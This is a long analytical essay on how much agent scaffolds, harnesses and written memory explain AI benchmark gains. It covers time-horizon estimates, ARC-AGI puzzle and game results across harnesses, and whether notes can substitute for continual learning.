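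In several tests the choice of harness hardly mattered. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three frontier models in three harnesses on AI research tasks, and the models ranked the same in every harness. Each model's best score out of three runs varied by at most 0.035 across harnesses, though its average varied more. In investment banking tasks, *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the harness had a modest effect on the quality of the work and a large effect on how long it took. It seems that a bad harness can ruin a capable model's results, while adequate ones often perform about equally well.

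Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard than models do, with benchmark and cost held constant. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy to about a hundredth.

That finding doesn't mean that scaffolds drove most of the progress since 2023. How much variation models explain depends on which models are in the sample, just as height explains little about success within a professional basketball league. All 18 models were frontier systems, and holding cost constant removes part of the difference between weak, cheap models and strong, expensive ones. Many of the scaffolds were also specific to a single benchmark and may not suit anything else. Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't show how scaffolds improved over time.

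### Reliability and half-life

A system that succeeds half the time isn't much of a substitute for a worker, so a higher standard may be fairer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between standards in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of fatal error in each minute of the task, with minutes measured in human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

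S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T is the 50% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 shows that the 80% horizon should be about 0.32T. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of T.

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | 99% horizon on Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | about 5 hours | about 14 minutes |

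The model uses the same compounding-error arithmetic as LeCun's argument, but the hazard counts only mistakes that the system fails to repair. A scaffold that catches half the fatal errors would halve the hazard and double every horizon. To complete hour-long tasks 80% of the time, GPT-4 would need a half-life of about three hours, so its scaffold would have to cut the hazard roughly 53-fold.

Real results don't follow the curve exactly. METR's early measurements gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, a ratio of four instead of the curve's three. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, because the agent fails quickly on some and rarely on others.

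The same variety makes the formula underestimate success on tasks far longer than a system's horizon. It gives GPT-4 about a seven-in-a-million chance of completing an hour-long task. Yet GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of the 300 software repairs in SWE-agent, and many of those would probably have taken a programmer much longer than 3.5 minutes. The formula is most useful near the measured horizon, where it shows how quickly useful task length shrinks as the required reliability rises.

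### The missing experiment

The web results come closest to testing an unchanged older model in newer software, but they cover only web tasks, and their scaffolds were built for those tasks. No published study seems to have tested GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o in a general-purpose 2026 scaffold across many kinds of unfamiliar work.

Researchers already know how to run such a study. *When Agents Fail* (2026) paired each of four models with each of four general-purpose harnesses on most of its benchmarks, repeated every task four times and analysed 52,168 runs. *MedicalHarness* (2026) specifies what to hold constant when the harness changes, including the tasks, exact model version, context window, deadline and random seeds.

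A test of this question would run GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and a 2026 frontier model in each of three scaffolds: the April 2023 version of Auto-GPT, a bare command-line loop and a current general-purpose harness. GPT-4 Turbo is a better choice than the original GPT-4 because its larger context window can hold a modern list of tools. The test should also include a fourth scaffold, a version of the current harness that engineers have adapted to GPT-4o using separate practice tasks, to reduce the mismatch between an old model and new software.

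The test tasks would have to be new to both the engineers and the models. People should also do the tasks, so that testers could calculate time horizons. Only some of the tasks should have automatic checks.

If GPT-4o's horizon rose from minutes to an hour or more on tasks both with and without a checker, the model had a good deal of general competence that the software of 2023 didn't bring out. If it rose only on tasks with a checker, Kambhampati's group would be right that the model mainly contributes ideas. A rise of only a few minutes would suggest that the weights are the main limit, especially if the frontier model did well even in the bare loop.

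### How much of the progress scaffolds explain

For now, we can make a rough estimate on tests that have scores for a GPT-4-class model in an early scaffold, a GPT-4-class model in a later scaffold, and a stronger system. The last column gives the share of the total rise that came from newer scaffolds without a newer class of model.

| Tasks | GPT-4-class, earlier scaffold | GPT-4-class, later scaffold | Stronger system | Share from scaffold |
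|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, all tasks | 14.4% | 54.6% | 71.2% | about 71% |
| WebArena, several sites | about 25% | 50.0% | 72.9% | about 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | about 29% |

The spread is plausible because web agents used to get lost, which a scaffold can fix with a map of the site or a way to backtrack. Repairing code depends more on understanding the program, so the core model matters more. The WebArena figures probably overstate how much scaffolds help, since so many designers worked on those tasks. Leaked problems probably inflate the newer models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

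The shares credited to the model and the scaffold also depend on which improvement is counted first. On the Game of 24, if GPT-4 replaces GPT-3.5 before the search is added, the model accounts for one point of the gain and the scaffold for 70. If the search is added first, the scaffold accounts for 16 points and the model for 55. Each improvement made the other more valuable, so neither order is the correct one.

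Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Davidson and colleagues (2023) that a search scaffold called LATS improved performance about as much as training with ten times more computing power would. That is a substantial gain for software that doesn't change the model's weights, but the estimate is for particular tasks.

Scaffolds probably explain much less of the growth in time horizons. Even if a 2026 scaffold made GPT-4's horizon ten times longer, which nobody has shown, it would reach only 35 minutes. That would account for a little over three of the eight or more doublings. The rest of the rise, to at least two working days, would still have to come from better core models.

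## Whether the competence belongs to the model or to the scaffold's designer

A better scaffold can multiply a GPT-4-class model's benchmark score, but the gain may have little to do with general intelligence. The scaffold may bring out abilities that would help with almost any task, or its designers may have built their own solution to that kind of task into the software. A loop that shows the model the result of its last command helps with nearly any task. WebNavigator's map of a website, by contrast, is useful only on that site.

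Much of the argument over how to interpret high scores has concerned the ARC-AGI puzzles. Chollet designed them to be new to anyone attempting them, so that preparation would help little. But GPT-4o in 2024 and frontier models in 2026 scored far higher in some scaffolds than in others.

### A new rule in every puzzle

The first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. In one example from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the rule is to find the object that appears most often. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and what an object is. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one.

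In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-4o solved only 9% of the 400 public puzzles and 5% of a semi-private set when testers simply asked it for the answers. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private set and uses it to check scores.

### 2,048 programs for one puzzle

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported scoring 50% on the public puzzles with GPT-4o. He had the model write many short programs, each a guess at the hidden rule, instead of the finished grid. Ordinary code then ran every program on the worked examples, which served as a verifier, and used the results to choose which programs should produce the answer. ARC Prize gives his score as 43%, with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

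Searching over many attempts can turn rare successes into frequent ones, but only if the model occasionally succeeds. If one program in 1,000 is right, 128 attempts have a 12% chance of including a correct one, and 2,048 attempts have an 87% chance. If a weaker model gets only one program in 100,000 right, 2,048 attempts have about a 2% chance.

Greenblatt also did a lot of the work himself. GPT-4o was unreliable at reading pictures of the grids, so he converted the grids into text and extracted some of their features with code. He wrote long prompts that included step-by-step reasoning, and later said he had spent much of his time on the prompts and the text format. He spent about $40,000 on calls to the model, probably including development as well as the final run. He estimated that the method used roughly 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as a leading entry in the official competition.

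### Dividing the credit

Some critics thought the intelligence behind this result was mainly Greenblatt's. He accepted part of the credit, but expected the same scaffold to solve almost nothing with GPT-2 or GPT-3, because those models can hardly program. He also pointed out that people rely on teaching, culture and organisations, and nobody takes this to mean they lack intelligence.

Greenblatt is very probably right that the model matters, but a large search can make up for a much weaker model. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 8% of a set of ARC puzzles when it could write only one program for each. A small open model with 7 billion parameters solved more when it could write about 6,000 per puzzle.

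Search can solve some of the puzzles without a language model. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, report that an ensemble of such systems solved nearly 50%. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, at 45%. A network that small is not a candidate for general intelligence, so a score of 43% or 50% can't be strong evidence of it.

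GPT-4o still contributed programming knowledge that the 2020 systems lacked. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* had outlined this type of solver, in which a designer creates a small programming language for describing grid changes and the computer searches for a program in that language that fits the examples. Greenblatt did not have to build such a language because GPT-4o could already write programs. Programming knowledge is useful for many other tasks, unlike his text format for coloured grids.

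### Chollet's objection to search

Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, discussed Greenblatt's method at an online event in October 2024. The method's accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Knoop estimated that, on this trend, beating ARC-AGI-1 would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. If beating it means reaching the prize target of 85%, this implies a gain of about 2.7 percentage points per doubling. He accepted that a large enough data centre could do this, but did not think the result would be AGI, because people consider only a few possible rules and check them in their heads.

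In his part of a joint talk with Knoop, Chollet compared skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a company that can build a road wherever one is needed. In his view, language models mostly retrieve programs they have memorised. As evidence, he cited the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The models could solve it for shifts that often appear online but failed on unusual ones.

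The comparison with human puzzle-solving is fairly weak. An AGI needn't think as people do, and nobody knows how many possibilities a brain discards before a person becomes aware of any. The simplified form of Chollet's formula doesn't clearly penalise the search either. GPT-4o gained no new experience of a puzzle by writing 2,048 programs from the same few examples, though Greenblatt's hand-written prompts count as prior knowledge.

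The search's dependence on an outside check is a more serious limitation. Greenblatt's code could find good programs among thousands only because every puzzle came with worked examples to test them against, and many jobs have no comparable check.

Chollet expected a combination of language models and program search to solve ARC-AGI, with the model narrowing the search to a manageable number of candidate programs. Greenblatt's scaffold was a crude version of this. He and Chollet disagreed more about what a solution would show than about how to solve the puzzles.

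### When ARC-AGI-1 stopped being hard

Later scaffolds scored much higher with stronger models. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* lists one in which Grok-4, a 2025 model, wrote instructions in English instead of code. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind. Frontier models have since nearly solved ARC-AGI-1, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.5% in ARC Prize's tests in July 2026.

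The ARC Prize Foundation believes preparation explains part of this progress. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few test puzzles would be truly new to the model. In one ARC Prize test, Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI.

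This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, but not that Google trained it to beat the test. The public puzzles are online, and the foundation accepts that the effect could be incidental. Still, a plain scaffold doesn't settle who deserves the credit, because developers can put knowledge of a task into the training data as well as into the software around the model.

### Games without instructions

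ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys, and in some games can click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a system isn't penalized for working out its moves in advance.

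The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game counted as solvable if at least two completed it. The best frontier model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

The foundation's official ranking excludes scaffolds built for these games. The foundation demonstrated the problem with an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, so all of its competence belongs to those players.

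The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the remaining public games, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University lets the model run Python code over its record of the game to look things up without filling its context window. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

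The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that the benefits of such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But the Duke harness did help on at least one new game, TR87, which was not among the three the researchers had worked with. Another explanation that fits these two results at least as well is that access to a long history may help in many games, but some games also need an ability the harness doesn't supply.

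Hidden games give designers a reason to keep their scaffolds general. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first prizes for open-source entries after a round that ended on June 30. The winner, Tufa Labs, had a small open model play by writing and running code, and reported that hand-made tools made the model do worse. The third-placed entry could generate and score several possible moves, but its best run didn't use this feature. Its author also found that results on the public games predicted the final ranking poorly. These results come from only a few teams, but they suggest that designers' ideas about how to play help little when the designers can't see the test.

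### Two settings and a tripled score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, July 2026).

The first problem was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The *retained reasoning* setting keeps the earlier reasoning in the conversation.

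The second problem was that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With *compaction*, the software summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, so the model can keep what it learned early in the game.

When OpenAI turned on both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure. It argues that the plain harness hid much of the model's ability, because the company trained the model with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

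OpenAI had an interest in the result, ran the test itself and used the easier public games. However, the engineers adapted the scaffold to the model, and neither setting contains any information about the games, so the improvement can't come from game knowledge built into the scaffold.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize took up the issue when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's semi-private scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies.

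| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also made the runs cheaper. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

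In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as with it set to "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Without private reasoning, the model may have written more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness kept. The adapter should also have had little private reasoning to retain at the "none" setting, so compaction may account for most of the difference there. Both explanations are guesses, because ARC Prize did not test retained reasoning and compaction separately.

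People soon began quoting the 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW had made the same mistake in its earlier coverage.

### Should the test supply the memory?

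ARC Prize defends the plain harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The harness supplies everything needed to play, so deciding what to write down is part of the challenge. This defense has some merit, because an AGI would often have to work with software that nobody had adapted to it.

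But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without writing it down. Using the Standard harness is more like testing someone who forgets every thought between moves and has only brief notes. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing an AI system with people, but the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because each company's adapter would differ. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

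The question of early AGI concerns the whole system, so the higher score is the relevant one, but it doesn't settle the question. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. TNW quotes Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### A vendor's 99.95%

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims an even larger improvement from a harness. Its post *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's 99.95% in the harness with the model's official score of 30.16%. The official score comes from the 55 semi-private games. The post doesn't name its set of games, but it mentions 25, the size of the public set. If Strands Agents used the public set, the two scores aren't comparable, and even a replay of human moves can score 100%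 on that set.

Strands Agents also describes the harness as the same minimal one that developers use in their products. The published code is less general than that suggests. It includes a special program that saves each game board as text in a file, and parts of PRO-LONG, a research harness that its makers tested on ARC-AGI-3. The toolkit may well be general, but this version includes preparation for the games.

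The result may still be accurate and useful. Opus 5 had to work out the games, and it wrote 734 scripts in the process, about 29 per game. But the claim comes from a company promoting its own product, and it is weak evidence of how the same system would perform on games its designers had never seen.

### Tools that the model writes itself

Those 734 scripts also matter because a scaffold's designer usually decides in advance which tools the model will need. If the model instead builds the tools after seeing the task, the knowledge in them comes from the system, not the designer.

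ARC Prize saw Astra do this in PRO-LONG, where it could run code. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another that predicted the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. For other games it wrote different tools, including search programs and working models of the rules.

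Astra also invented a shorthand in the Standard harness, where it couldn't run code and nobody had given it a notation suited to those games. It recorded positions, the lengths of moving parts and planned moves in a compact form resembling algebra.

This is much better evidence of general competence than a good score in a scaffold full of prepared tools. In Chollet's terms, the designer adds less prior knowledge and the system does more of the adapting. In PRO-LONG, the designer still supplies a place to run code and a way to keep records. But people also use computers and paper they didn't invent, and how they use them still shows their intelligence. ARC Prize rightly adds that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the PRO-LONG results aren't a fair comparison with people.

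### Signs of a general scaffold

We can judge how general a scaffold is without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. The rule for drawing a system's boundary, fixing all the parts before choosing the tasks, works here too. ARC Prize partly enforces this rule by keeping games hidden, but designers still know that the test will consist of grid games with a few keys. A stricter test would use the scaffold that played the games, unchanged, to repair software and answer research questions. Greenblatt thought this kind of test was reasonable, and expected a general-purpose scaffold to do substantially worse than his own on ARC-AGI-1.

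Testers can also replace the core model with a weaker one or remove it. If the score hardly changes, the competence comes mainly from the scaffold. A large drop shows that the system needs the model, but not that the model contributes general ability, because a special-purpose scaffold can also depend heavily on its model.

The table applies these ideas to the scaffolds above. Its entries are judgements based on published descriptions, because nobody has run all the scaffolds on the same set of unrelated tasks.

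| Scaffold | Prepared for ARC tasks? | Useful elsewhere without changes? | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of human moves | Yes, for the exact games | No | Nothing |
| Greenblatt's program search | Yes, for the puzzle format | No | Candidate programs |
| Duke harness | Yes, using three games | Probably in part | Moves, and code to search its history |
| Strands Agents' version | Yes, at least for the game format | Only the underlying toolkit | Plans and 734 scripts |
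| Provider Adapter | No sign of it in the memory features | Yes, OpenAI uses the same features in its products | Strategy and moves |

By this standard, the Provider Adapter is a general-purpose scaffold and Greenblatt's is task-specific. That doesn't prove that Astra is general, because OpenAI could have trained it on similar games, and inspecting the scaffold can't rule that out. ARC Prize has not shown that this happened, and the hidden games differ from the public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for.

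### The 2026 scores and GPT-4-class models

None of the ARC-AGI-3 scores above comes from a GPT-4-class model. Even Astra's 96.7% without reasoning effort is almost no evidence about GPT-4o, because Astra still benefits from more than two further years of progress in training when the setting limits how much it reasons.

GPT-4o solved 5% to 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when asked directly and 43% to 50% in a scaffold that Greenblatt had built for them. The higher score shows that GPT-4o could often write a correct program if it had thousands of attempts and a reliable check. But Greenblatt designed the search, chose the text format and noticed that the worked examples could serve as a verifier, so the score doesn't show that GPT-4o could have done any of this. A general intelligence would have to do much of it for itself.

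The two settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol would probably help GPT-4o less. Retaining reasoning would add almost nothing, because any reasoning GPT-4-class models write out is in their visible replies, which the official harness already carries forward to the next turn.

Compaction could help more, since the games produce a great deal of text. One screen has 4,096 cells. If each cell takes one token, which OpenAI says is roughly true of its newer models, the original GPT-4's context window couldn't hold two screens along with the instructions. GPT-4o's would hold about 31, which is not many for a game with several levels. A scaffold could fit in more by describing only the important objects on each screen. If the designer decided which objects were important, much of the credit would again belong to the designer, but if GPT-4o decided this itself in a game it had never seen, the result would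 be evidence of its own competence.

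## Whether written notes can stand in for learning

New employees are slow in their first week and much better after six months because they remember corrections and build on them. When an AI system improves in this lasting way after deployment, researchers call it continual learning. A GPT-4-class model can't do this alone because its weights don't change with use. If a scaffold's notes can produce the same lasting improvement, sceptics lose one of their main reasons for denying that such a system is an early AGI.

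### Monday's rules on Friday

Suppose an agent files invoices for a firm. On Monday a clerk corrects it several times, explaining, for example, that a subsidiary's invoices go under the parent company's name. On Friday an invoice arrives from Hartley Freight, a subsidiary. The agent could have kept Monday's rule in its context window, in external memory or in the model's weights.

The context window can hold Monday's whole conversation, including the agent's mistakes and the clerk's explanations. The agent doesn't have to search for the rule, because the model processes all of this text on every call. The model may also pick up a pattern that the clerk never stated, an ability called in-context learning. But if each day's work produces 50,000 tokens, GPT-4o's window overflows on Wednesday, and the original GPT-4's is full by mid-morning on Monday. The scaffold can summarise the older text,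 but this process, called compaction, can lose information. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites research in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in an agent's context and silently dropped rules about how it should behave.

External memory can hold far more text, word for word, for as long as the firm wants, but the agent has to find the right note. The name on Friday's invoice, "Hartley Freight", doesn't appear in the note about subsidiaries, so a search for it may return nothing useful. Anything the model didn't write down on Monday is lost, often including the reason for a rule.

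Engineers could also train the model further on Monday's corrected invoices. The weights can absorb patterns that nobody wrote down, and the model applies them on Friday without looking anything up. But the firm can't easily read a learned rule or delete it when the policy changes. The new training may also damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Tablan and colleagues add that every update requires training equipment and new evaluation and safety checks, which many organisations can't afford.

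### Voyager's library of programs

The best evidence that notes can be enough for a GPT-4-class model comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent whose notes are working programs. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current equipment, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a program to do it. The game returns messages about missing materials and code errors, and a separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task is complete. If four rounds of corrections don't produce a working program, the agent moves on to another task.

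The scaffold leaves GPT-4's weights unchanged and stores each successful program in a vector database under a description of what the program does. For a later task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best, and GPT-4 can build a new program out of them.

In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tried. They then put the agents into a new world with empty inventories and gave them four new tasks. Each version had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 rounds. The table shows the number of successes, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

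| New task | Auto-GPT | Auto-GPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 0 | 1 (39) | 2 (36) | 3 (19) |
| Golden sword | 0 | 1 (30) | 3 (30) | 3 (18) |
| Lava bucket | 0 | 0 | 3 (27) | 3 (21) |
| Compass | 0 | 2 (30) | 3 (26) | 3 (18) |

Wang and colleagues tested a version of Auto-GPT that they had rewritten for Minecraft. Giving it Voyager's library of stored programs raised its successes from none to four in 12 attempts, which is good evidence that the programs were useful outside the scaffold that produced them. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without the library, so the library mainly made it faster, reducing the average from about 30 rounds to 19.

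The library also mattered more as the game went on. In the first world, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about equally quickly with and without it. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs. Without the library, the agent's discoveries tended to level off. We would expect this pattern from an agent that learns, since its lead should grow with experience, but three runs per version is very few.

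The notes depended heavily on the rest of the scaffold. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order, the agent found 93% fewer items, and removing the GPT-4 check reduced the number by 73%. That check worked far better than GPT-4's reviews of its own reasoning in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, probably because it could compare the task with what the agent was carrying. The core model also mattered, as the agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

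Voyager had an important advantage in Minecraft because people have written about the game at great length online, and GPT-4 already knew a lot about how to make things in it. Much of what Voyager learned was how to turn that knowledge into working code. The model has no such knowledge of a firm's private filing rules. Still, Voyager built its library of programs from nothing by trial and error, so it has a much better claim to the competence in them than GPT-4o has to the website map that WebNavigator's software prepared for it.

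### Lessons from failed attempts

*Reflexion* (2023) describes an agent that stores sentences instead of programs. After an attempt, the agent receives feedback, which may be only "failed". The model writes a short summary of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. If the clerk rejected the Hartley invoice, the lesson might be to check whether a company has a parent before filing anything under its name.

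The method improved results by 22 percentage points on the household text game AlfWorld over 12 rounds of learning. It also gained 20% on questions that require combining several facts, and up to 11% on short Python programs. These are large gains from a few sentences of notes. But the model uses those notes to retry the same task, so some of the gain may come from ruling out answers that have already failed. Improving on a repeated task is a kind of learning, but in most jobs it matters more that the learning carries over to new tasks.

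The memory can also be very small. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), which reimplements the method, keeps at most three lessons and discards the oldest when a fourth arrives, so an agent might lose a rule within hours of learning it. In Minecraft, Wang and colleagues' version of Reflexion failed to make even a wooden tool in three runs. However, they had adapted it from text tasks, and it had nothing like Voyager's task proposals, which break the vague goal of exploring into specific tasks.

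### Memory or workaround

Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 zero for long-term memory storage, think such methods disguise the problem. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a strength, such as a long context window, to make up for an ability the model lacks. They object that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and are inadequate for jobs that need weeks of accumulated material. They also think retrieval from a database hides the lack of a memory that develops with experience. Reynolds likewise says that current models use long contexts and retrieval to "fake persistence".

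One test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose closely resembles the filing case. Testers teach the AI a new procedure for cleaning up a certain type of dataset, give it a week's worth of other experiences, then ask it to clean up a dataset of that type. An agent with a decent notes file could probably pass, but the ban on external tools would probably disqualify it.

Written notes are extremely well suited to most of the other memory tests, such as recalling a phone number, a limerick or a list of words after 48 hours. A database can return a phone number perfectly after ten years. If that isn't real memory, the reason must be something these tests hardly measure, such as whether experience improves the agent's judgement.

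Hendrycks and colleagues' suggested remedy also adds something to the model. They mention a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system would keep adjusting as it gained experience. So being outside the original network can't be the only objection to notes. A better objection is that a note affects only calls whose prompts include it, while an adapter can affect everything the model does. If this is the difference that matters, notes should work well for explicit rules and badly for skills that are hard to put into words.

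### The saxophone student

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, based his version of the objection on his own attempts to use the models for work. He spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models about five out of ten at these tasks and found no way to make them improve as his human editors had.

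Patel compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those instructions. Patel thinks no instructions could be good enough, because people learn an instrument by trying, listening and adjusting.

He accepts that models learn within a session. When he rewrites a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph improve, but this feel for his style disappears when the session ends. Summaries preserve this kind of learning poorly. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

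Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he wrote that companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

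Cotra likewise doubts that a better scaffold would be enough. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she suggested that agents' weakness at learning and remembering helps explain why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at one-off tasks. Her remark is an informed opinion, made in a footnote with no experiment behind it. But she was discussing agents of the Claude Opus 4.5 generation, and if they had this weakness, GPT-4 almost certainly did too.

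The saxophone comparison understates how much notes can help a language model, because Patel's students are all beginners and the model already reads and writes competently. An experienced saxophonist could benefit a good deal from a colleague's written advice on a difficult piece. The usefulness of notes therefore depends on what their reader can already do, so they should help the models of 2026 more than GPT-4. The comparison also fits taste better than rules, since a filing rule is already in words, but Patel would struggle to write down what makes a clip worth posting.

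### Replies to the objection

Ryan Greenblatt, whose program search raised GPT-4o's ARC score, replied in the comments on Patel's essay. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought the difference between people and models was one of degree. In his view, people notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning could work in much the same way. Current models, he said, are worse at judging their own results and need more examples to learn the same thing. He thought it very plausible that progress would come from building on in-context learning.

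He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. Agents in mid-2025 failed to match software engineers who had three hours for a task, and he thought this was usually because the agents were confused or managed the work badly. This is a good reply to Patel, but it does little to support the case for a scaffolded GPT-4. An agent that can't tell whether its filing was right will write down the wrong lesson, and better storage won't correct the mistake.

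In the same comments, an *AI 2027* co-author, who helped write that scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that developers would start with clumsy solutions, such as training a model every week on data that includes its recent work. A weekly update would probably arrive too late for Friday's invoice, so even a model whose weights change would need notes between updates.

People depend on written records too. Zhou and colleagues compare an agent's external memory to writing and printing, which reduced how much people had to remember and left them free to plan and invent. But people also learn from the records they use. A new filing clerk checks the manual often, but after a month rarely needs it and can recognise a case that it doesn't cover. Written records help a person whose memory already works, while a GPT-4 agent has to use them for everything it learns.

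A more direct reply is that an employer has no reason to care where the learning is stored. If the agent files the Hartley invoice correctly on Friday and handles new kinds of document better every month, it has learned the job. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that a system can keep learning without constant changes to its weights if one process updates the notes and another improves how the agent manages them. It also concedes that "current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments".

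This reply is convincing for any definition of AGI based on what a system can do. It also means that anyone who argues that notes can stand in for learning has to show that notes improve the system's performance, because having a memory file is not evidence that they do.

### Full histories against notes

Many memory benchmarks don't measure whether an agent improves. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, separates tests of storing and finding information from tests of drawing general lessons from experience. An agent that is given a rule for filing invoices on Monday and can quote it on Friday passes the first kind of test, even if it then puts an invoice in the wrong folder.

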